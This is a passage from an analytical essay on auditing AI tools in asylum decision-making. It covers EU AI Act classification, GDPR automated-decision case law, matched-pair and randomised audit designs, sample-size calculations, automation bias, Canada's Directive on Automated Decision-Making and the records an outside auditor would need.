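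The draft's treatment of summarisers is also hard to reconcile with its example of a tool that organises a case file. That tool is exempt only if it omits nothing and does not rank documents by importance, but a summariser has to decide what is important and omit the rest. The Commission would deny the exemption to a summariser that adds things the applicant did not say. However, classification depends on what the provider intends, and no provider intends its model to invent facts. The case for calling a summariser high-risk is strongest when officials read the summary instead of the transcript, because the tool then selects the evidence they see.

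The dialect recogniser DIAS would probably not qualify for an exemption from high-risk classification. The German government describes DIAS as one indication among several, available before the interview. That description could support an exemption, but the Commission accepts information as preparatory only if it is general, such as references to the relevant law, and a percentage for Levantine Arabic is a finding about one applicant. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* also gives software that infers a person's likely origin from recorded speech as an example of a high-risk system.

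The Commission rejects the argument that lie detectors are only supplementary indicators, which a provider might also make about a credibility score, because their output directly influences the examination of the case. It also treats tools that assess the plausibility of a written account as high-risk. Scoring an applicant's reliability looks like profiling too, which would rule out the exemption from high-risk status. The provider might reply that it scores the testimony and not the person, a distinction that also divides scholars of credibility. Even if a regulator accepted this, the score would still evaluate the case and so could not count as preparatory.

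Under the draft, a program that compares two statements is exempt if it only highlights word-for-word differences, and high-risk if it labels any of them a credibility concern. An official who believes that truthful people give the same account each time may draw the wrong conclusion from either kind of program.

### When the duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

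The Act will generally apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. BAMF could therefore run DIAS until that date without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the system's design significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the software on new recordings, as BAMF has done before, would count as such a change.

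The grace period covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already in use, so another country could apparently adopt an identical tool in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

The postponement does not expressly cover the section of the Act that contains the registration duty. But that duty depends on whether a system is high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so registration may have little practical effect before then.

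### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR has applied since 2018, with no grace period for old asylum software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. A refusal of asylum has such effects. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, which asylum files usually contain.

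In December 2023 the Court of Justice weakened an argument that asylum authorities can make, that Article 22 does not affect them because an official signs every decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

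By the same reasoning, a credibility score could be an automated decision if officials nearly always refused the people it marked as untruthful. The comparison is not exact, because one company calculated the credit score and another refused the loan, whereas an asylum authority may both calculate the score and decide the claim. The Court was partly concerned that splitting these tasks would cost borrowers their rights if the score itself did not count as a decision. Asylum officials also assess future risk separately, though this matters little once they have rejected the central facts.

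Under the SCHUFA test, whether officials draw strongly on a tool is a question of fact, and answering it requires records of how often they depart from the tool's output. BAMF could not tell Beck precisely how dialect reports affect its final decisions, so the test would be difficult to apply to DIAS.

### The psychological tests in case F

The Court considered a supposedly scientific credibility test in January 2018, in *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal*. F, a Nigerian man, had applied for asylum in Hungary, saying he feared persecution because he was gay. The Hungarian authority found no fundamental contradictions in his account but judged him not credible because a psychologist could not confirm his sexual orientation. The psychologist had asked him to interpret inkblots, draw a person in the rain and take the Szondi test, in which people choose between portrait photographs.

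The Court accepted that authorities may consult experts if the experts' methods respect fundamental rights. Officials must not base a decision solely on an expert's report or treat its conclusions as binding. The Court also ruled out using such personality tests to indicate an applicant's sexual orientation, because they interfere disproportionately with private life.

Several of the Court's reasons could apply to software. F had formally agreed to the tests, but the Court doubted that someone whose future depends on the authority can consent freely. The same doubt would make it hard to rely on consent to justify automated decisions under the GDPR. The Court also held that a test can be justified only if its methods are reliable enough by the standards of the international scientific community. It said that even a fairly reliable result would give only an approximate picture, which would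 be of limited use when the applicant's statements were already consistent.

A lie detector tested on nine pairs of volunteers would probably not meet that standard, nor would a language model that is right about 55 per cent of the time. But the Court did not say how reliable a test must be, and the case concerned sexual orientation, which is especially intimate. Using a program to compare two transcripts is less intrusive than the tests F took, so a court might allow it even if it were no more accurate. The Court was interpreting the 2011 Qualification Directive, which the EU has since replaced, but it also relied on the Charter right to private life, which still applies.

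### Accuracy where nobody knows the truth

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to state in the instructions for use how accurate a system is and how they measured its accuracy. Providers of AI systems used in asylum cases do not have to submit those instructions to the EU database, so applicants may never see the figures. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not prescribe any.

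A tester can compare a summary with the transcript, or a dialect result with the opinion of several linguists, but has no such reference for a credibility score. Its provider could instead declare how often the score agrees with past decisions, which Article 15 does not expressly rule out. By that measure, a model that reproduced every past decision, including the mistaken ones, would count as perfectly accurate.

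## How an audit could detect wrongful disbelief

An auditor cannot tell from asylum files alone how often a tool contributes to wrongful disbelief, but can build test cases from accounts already known to be true, change one feature of an account at a time, and randomly choose which real claims go through the tool. Authorities usually publish weaker evidence than these methods would provide.

### Why the usual measures miss the error

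A tool that agrees with officials may only be repeating their mistakes, as in the invented example of the applicants with PTSD. Internal quality reviews look more promising because a second person reads the file. The Home Office scores decisions from 1 (best) to 5. Tuckett calculated that 54 per cent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, 40 per cent were unsatisfactory but reached the correct outcome, and 6 per cent were unsatisfactory and wrong. In the Home Office's own analysis for the same period, 62 per cent were satisfactory, and inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Because these two counts of the same reviews differ by eight percentage points, an audit that relied on them could miss a large effect of a tool.

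Reviewers also see only what reached the file, so checking a summary against its transcript would not reveal what the interview missed. If nobody asked a woman why she had changed a date, her explanation is missing and the refusal may look sound. For UNHCR's *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), auditors observed interviews and read files. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the full basis of the claim was unclear in 19 of 60 interviews they reviewed.

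Appeals bring in a new decision-maker and sometimes new evidence, but they cover only some cases. Statisticians call this a selective labels problem: the first decision determines which cases ever get a second result. Take 1,000 truthful applicants, with invented numbers:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful applicants disbelieved and refused | 200 | 250 |
| Those who appeal | 120 | 100 |
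| Those who win | 72 | 60 |
| Errors that appeals never reveal | 128 | 190 |

Successful appeals fall from 72 to 60 even though the tool has caused 50 more wrongful refusals. This could happen if the additional people it harms are less likely to find a lawyer. The success rate of appeals stays at 60 per cent, so an auditor could not detect the extra wrongful refusals from either figure.

Gaps in British records would make an audit harder. Tuckett found that after the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it could not supply its decision-making units with appeal results. Electronic Immigration Network reports that a parliamentary committee later concluded that significant gaps remained between the Home Office's systems and the courts'. The unit that reviews some refusals before appeal does record its reasons. It found that 74 per cent of the refusals it withdrew were wrong or partly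 flawed, but that figure excludes the refusals it did not withdraw.

Selective results can also feed back into a tool. If a flag leads to a harsher interview and then a refusal, and developers train the tool on that refusal, the flag will seem to have been right. Foxglove, a British non-profit, says it found such feedback loops in a visa-sorting algorithm that the Home Office withdrew in 2020 after Foxglove challenged it in court.

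User satisfaction is even weaker evidence, because users can report only the errors they notice. When an MP asked about the error rates of the British tools, the minister, Norris, cited the 9 per cent of pilot summaries that specialists had removed and the 23 per cent of users who were not fully confident in the rest. The second figure measures users' confidence, not errors. In the inspector's 2025 survey, 138 decision-makers rated the accuracy and relevance of the AI tools they had used. Of these, 52 per cent gave favourable ratings and 15 per cent unfavourable ones, but the survey did not test whether the ratings were accurate.

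The Verfassungsblog essay calls for independent validation of asylum AI "against legally relevant outcomes". But it says those outcomes contain arbitrary differences, so an auditor also needs tests that do not depend on them.

### A matched-pair test, step by step

In a matched-pair test, an auditor gives a tool two inputs that differ in one feature and compares the outputs. The test can show whether the tool penalises a changed date or a late disclosure, even if nobody knows how many real applicants lie.

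1. Choose a true account, ideally one whose central events appear in court records, medical evidence or news reports. Get the person's consent and replace identifying details.
2. Write a second version that changes one feature and leaves the central events alone. Have a clinician, an interpreter or a linguist check that a truthful person could have given it.
3. Run both versions under the settings that officials use, in random order and in separate sessions.
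4. Run the unchanged version several times as well. Language models can give different answers to the same input, and the auditor needs to know how much the output varies by itself.
5. Compare the scores or flags. For a summarising tool, have markers who do not know which version they are reading check each summary against a list of important facts, qualifications and explanations.
6. Repeat the test with many accounts, and count how often the change made the result worse and how often it made it better.

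The table shows possible changes to the account of a woman whom soldiers arrested at a protest.

| Feature | First version | Second version | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral date | Both interviews put the arrest on 12 May | The second interview says 14 May | A lower score, or a summary that reports a contradiction without her explanation |
| Detail | "Two soldiers pushed me into a van with a broken window" | "They took me away" | A flag for vagueness |
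| Late disclosure | She mentions rape at the first interview | She first mentions it at the second and explains the delay | A flag, or a summary that omits the reason |
| Dialect | Standard Nigerian English | Nigerian Pidgin with the same content | Any change in the assessment |

A tool that ignores its input would pass all four tests, so the auditor should also include changes that ought to affect the output. For example, if a reliable passport stamp shows that the woman was in another country on the day of the arrest, a tool described as checking consistency should detect the contradiction.

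DIAS, the German dialect recogniser, analyses speech, so an auditor would need to vary how people speak rather than change written words. The auditor could record people who grew up speaking two dialects as they describe the same picture in each, or compare a speaker's formal and everyday Arabic. The recordings should match real ones in length and telephone quality.

A second stage can measure whether the change affects officials' judgments. The auditor gives every official the same underlying file and one of the two versions of the output, chosen at random. If more officials disbelieve the woman when the summary omits her reason for late disclosure, the omission has affected their judgment. If they all read the transcript and reach the same conclusion, human review has worked, at least in the test.

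Illingworth has tried something close to the fourth step. He reconstructed the unpublished British prompt, sat an asylum interview himself and ran the interview through the prompt a hundred times to see how the summary changed. An outsider's reconstruction can expose a general weakness of such summaries, but auditors would need the actual prompt to test the tool itself.

Matched pairs measure how a tool responds to a feature, but they don't measure its accuracy. A tool that disbelieved every applicant would treat both versions of an account alike. Measuring wrongful disbelief requires a larger set of true accounts.

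### A test with resettled refugees

Refugees who already have secure status can provide such accounts, as they did in the 2002 study of Kosovans and Bosnians. An auditor could interview volunteers twice, several months apart, using official questions and ordinary interpreters. Clinicians would assess them separately for PTSD and depression. The auditor would then run the tool on the transcripts. If the accounts were true, every one the tool flagged as fabricated would be a false positive.

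That condition needs checking, because secure status does not prove that a person's story is accurate. Outside records can confirm some accounts, and volunteers have little reason to lie if the auditor promises that nothing they say will reach the immigration authorities. But volunteers may be calmer and more used to telling their story than new applicants, so the test could underestimate how often the tool would flag truthful people in real interviews.

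Without fabricated accounts, the test cannot show how many of them the program would flag, and a program that never flagged anyone would get a perfect result. A program that flags 20 per cent of truthful accounts is worthless if it also flags 20 per cent of fabricated ones, but could be useful if it flags 90 per cent of them. The test also cannot show what share of all flags would be wrong, because that also depends on how common fabricated accounts are.

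Even so, a bad result can be enough to reject a tool. A tool that flags 60 per cent of truthful accounts can be at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely to flag a lie as a truthful account. If one claim in five were fabricated and the tool caught every lie, it would flag 200 fabricated and 480 truthful claims out of every 1,000 claims, so 71 per cent of the people it flagged would be telling the truth.

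A good audit result warrants more caution than a bad one, because a tool that flags none of 100 true accounts could still have a false positive rate of about 3 per cent. With 30 accounts, the rate could be almost 10 per cent.

The auditor could also ask some volunteers to invent a story or borrow a relative's, with time to rehearse, to estimate roughly how many lies the tool detects. But these volunteers would risk nothing by failing, which is also a weakness of laboratory research on lying. The estimate would therefore be less trustworthy than the false positive rate.

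### Letting applicants read their own summaries

An auditor can check a summarising tool by comparing its output with the transcript, without knowing whether the account is true. Omissions are hard to spot, however. As Illingworth argues, people cannot see an omission unless, like the applicant, they already know what should be there.

In an omission check, an interpreter would read the summary to the applicant, who would first say from memory what was wrong or missing. The applicant would then go through the transcript and add anything else. Two trained markers would separately decide whether each point appears in the transcript and whether it bears on a material fact. Their review would guard against applicants trying to improve their case afterwards and complaints about details that any short summary has to drop.

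The auditor should report omissions separately from invented facts. In Britain, a summary can pass even if it leaves something out, so publishing the relevance scores that specialists already record would reveal more than the pass rate does.

Some complaints would concern statements that the interpreter did not translate, or that the applicant wanted to make but had no chance to. The auditor should record these separately because they are not the tool's errors. There could be many, given what UNHCR found in the 60 interviews.

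Rereading an account of torture can be distressing, so applicants should be free to refuse the check or to let a lawyer do it for them. Those who agree may be better educated or less traumatised than the rest. If the tool makes more mistakes with traumatised people, the audit could then underestimate its error rate.

### Random assignment of real cases

Random assignment is the best way to measure effects that appear only when officials use a tool in ordinary work. The authority's computer randomly selects which claims get a summary, and officials handle the others in the usual way. With enough cases, the two groups will contain similar shares of truthful people, traumatised people and strong claims.

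In the British pilot, Home Office researchers did not report assigning cases or officials at random. The pilot was also small. Even if the researchers had recorded the outcome of all 429 logged cases, and about half had ended in refusal, they would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in refusal rates only if it was at least about 16 percentage points. Differences between individual officials would have weakened the comparison further.

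In a larger trial, the auditor would compare how often officials rejected a material fact as not credible with and without the tool. The overall refusal rate is less useful, since some people are refused even though officials believe them. If the rate of disbelief were 30 per cent without the tool and 35 per cent with it, the tool would have caused the increase, unless the difference was due to chance. The trial could not show whether the additional people disbelieved were telling the truth.

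An audit could show whether officials' reasons were sound. An expert who doesn't know which cases had summaries can check every contradiction cited in a refusal against the transcript. If a refusal says that a man gave two dates for his arrest, but the transcript shows that he corrected himself, the official made a mistake whether or not the arrest happened. If such mistakes were more common in cases with summaries, that would be direct evidence of harm.

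### How many cases an audit needs

British specialists failed 45 of 203 ACS summaries (22 per cent) on first review. If those 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate is probably between about 17 and 28 per cent (Wilson method, 95 per cent confidence). Counting only the 30 failures on second review, the range is 11 to 20 per cent. Both ranges are above the pilot's 9 per cent, but that figure has its own margin of error and is based on a different definition of failure.

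Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3 per cent of summaries, but how the specialists chose the 203 they checked matters much more than that percentage. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases it contains, so a random sample of 203 is almost as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000. If the specialists picked summaries that looked doubtful, the true failure rate could be well below 17 per cent, and checking thousands more chosen in the same way would not correct the error.

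Comparing two groups takes more cases than estimating one rate. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the failure rates in the two groups. The approximate number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the groups do not differ. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200.

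| Failure rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,839 |

The 203 British summaries would therefore be too few to compare groups of applicants. If 20 of them concerned people with PTSD and six of those failed, the failure rate for that group could be from about 15 to 52 per cent. An auditor should choose enough cases from each group to be compared, and decide on the comparisons in advance. Someone who tests 20 features at 5 per cent significance will on average get one false alarm even if the tool treats everyone alike.

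Matched pairs need fewer accounts because each account is compared with an altered version of itself. Suppose a tool flags 10 per cent of original accounts and 20 per cent of altered ones, and its result differs within 15 per cent of pairs. About 116 accounts would be enough to detect the difference, instead of two groups of 197. Only the pairs in which the result changes count as evidence. If the result changes in 30 of 200 pairs and is worse for the altered account in 25 of them, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is about one in 3,000. Two hundred versions of one woman's story would not be enough, however, because the tool might react to something peculiar to her.

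### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Authorities usually rely on officials to correct a tool's errors, so an audit has to test the officials too. Research on automation bias gives mixed results. The review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

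*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more willing to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern, but it took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them cautious.

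These results are compatible, because people can trust software no more than they trust an expert and still fail to notice when either is wrong. They also concern advice, which an official can reject, whereas a summary offers none. An official with no reason to doubt the summary may never look for a sentence it left out.

British evidence suggests that reviewing summaries is hard even for specialists. If the 56 summaries that went to second review included all 45 that failed the first, specialists must have passed at least 15, or a third, of those their colleagues had failed. Tuckett reports that senior staff found only 38 per cent of specialists' assessments of asylum decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025. An audit should therefore use at least two independent markers and publish how often they agree.

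Ministers say that officials must read all the evidence, but Open Rights Group points out that officials do not have to check the AI's output against its source. An official could read both documents without comparing them. An auditor could test for this by planting errors in summaries of test cases, such as changing "seven days" to "ten days", and measuring what share officials correct. The auditor should also plant omissions, and should never use live claims.

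The same method could test possible remedies. The Verfassungsblog essay suggests software that gives an explanation for each possible outcome, so that officials have to reconsider the one they have chosen. An authority could find out whether this helps by giving the software to half the officials in the test.

### What Canada requires

Canada has had general rules for government decision software since 2019. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says this includes tools that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A summariser like ACS would therefore probably fall under the directive,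 whereas the European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt some summarisers from the AI Act's main duties.

Before launch, the institution must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. Requirements increase with the level, from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact, to Level IV, for decisions whose effects are often "irreversible and perpetual". A refusal that returns someone to torture fits Level IV.

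| Requirement | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and a course | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

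Before launch, the institution must also test the data and the model for unintended bias and publish the peer review or a plain summary of it. After launch, it must monitor the results. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to test every released version and to let outside parties audit it. This right would prevent suppliers from blocking outside audits by claiming commercial secrecy, which is a common obstacle.

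The directive does not, however, say which bias tests to run, how many cases to use or what false positive rate is too high. An institution could satisfy the wording by comparing refusal rates between nationalities, which would not show whether truthful people with PTSD were being disbelieved. The institution also completes the impact assessment itself and selects the reviewers, who may include a paid contractor. Outside auditors get access only if the government authorises them.

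Canada reviews the directive regularly, and the 2023 changes strengthened the rules on publication and bias testing. According to the Canadian government wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* (GCcollab), officials planned to publish the results of a fourth review in late spring 2025. An asylum authority could adopt the directive's rules on publication and access and add the tests described above.

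### Privacy, missing data, artificial cases and cost

Asylum files name relatives, informants and political contacts, and a leak could endanger people who never left the applicant's home country. This risk is a good reason not to give copies to every researcher, but an auditor can work on the authority's secure computers and publish only totals. Matched-pair tests can use altered accounts from volunteers. Applicants with pending claims may feel unable to refuse a request from the authority, so a separate body should recruit them, and officials should not learn who took part.

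Missing health data is a harder problem, because the Home Office has not routinely recorded vulnerabilities and applicants without a recorded diagnosis may still be ill. Suppose half of all applicants have PTSD, and that summaries fail in 20 per cent of their cases and 10 per cent of other applicants' cases. If the files record only half of the PTSD cases, the group without a recorded diagnosis would have a failure rate of about 13 per cent. The measured gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to less than seven, and the auditor would need about 490 cases in each group instead of 200. Clinical interviews with consenting volunteers avoid this problem, which is another advantage of testing resettled refugees.

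Artificial test cases are shorter and tidier than real transcripts, and a supplier could tune its tool to a published test. Auditors can reduce both problems by changing single features in real transcripts and keeping some cases secret. Passing would still be limited evidence that a tool is safe in practice, and only a randomised trial would test it under ordinary working conditions. But if a tool rates a true account as less credible because one date was changed, its developers need to explain that fault, even if the test case is artificial.

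The transcript checks seem to require little work for a system of this size. In the British pilot, reviewing a transcript without ACS took about 72 minutes. If two people each spent that long on 400 cases, they would need 960 hours, or roughly half a year of one full-time employee's work. ACS would save that much time in about 2,500 cases if it really saves 23 minutes in each. The Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, according to a figure Illingworth cites. The test with refugees would cost considerably more than the transcript checks because it would also need interpreters, clinicians and new interviews.

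A randomised trial would need more cases but add little work. Detecting a rise in disbelief from 30 to 35 per cent takes about 1,400 cases in each group, or 2,800 in all, which is about a sixth of the average monthly caseload.

### The records an outside auditor would need

Most of these tests are impossible unless the authority has kept records of what the tool produced, what the official saw and what the applicant said, because an auditor may arrive two years after a refusal.

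| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, settings and thresholds, with dates | Run the same tool on test accounts |
| Audio, the applicant's original words and the English transcript | Separate interpreting errors from software errors |
| Every output as the official saw it, including deleted or corrected versions | Trace a false contradiction to its source |
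| When the official opened the output, the transcript and other evidence | Check whether the official opened the transcript before deciding |
| Findings on each material fact, separate from the assessment of risk | Distinguish disbelief from other reasons for refusal |
| Withdrawals, appeals and later claims, linked to the first decision | Follow cases and see which ones have no second result |
| Language, interpreter, delay between interviews and, with consent, health information | Compare error rates between groups |
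| How the authority selected cases for the tool and for quality checks | Judge whether a sample is random |
| Error reports, overrides and the results of all earlier tests | Find known faults and unpublished failures |

Opening a document does not prove that someone read it, so viewing times can only support other evidence. The authority also needs to keep records of applicants it believed and cases handled without the tool, because an auditor who receives only refusals or complaints cannot calculate an error rate.

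In Britain, much of this material is missing or closed to outsiders. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has withheld details of how it tests the tools, as well as the ACS prompt. The parliamentary committee that examined the asylum system found that officials could not confidently provide even some basic key figures, including the number of repeated appeals.
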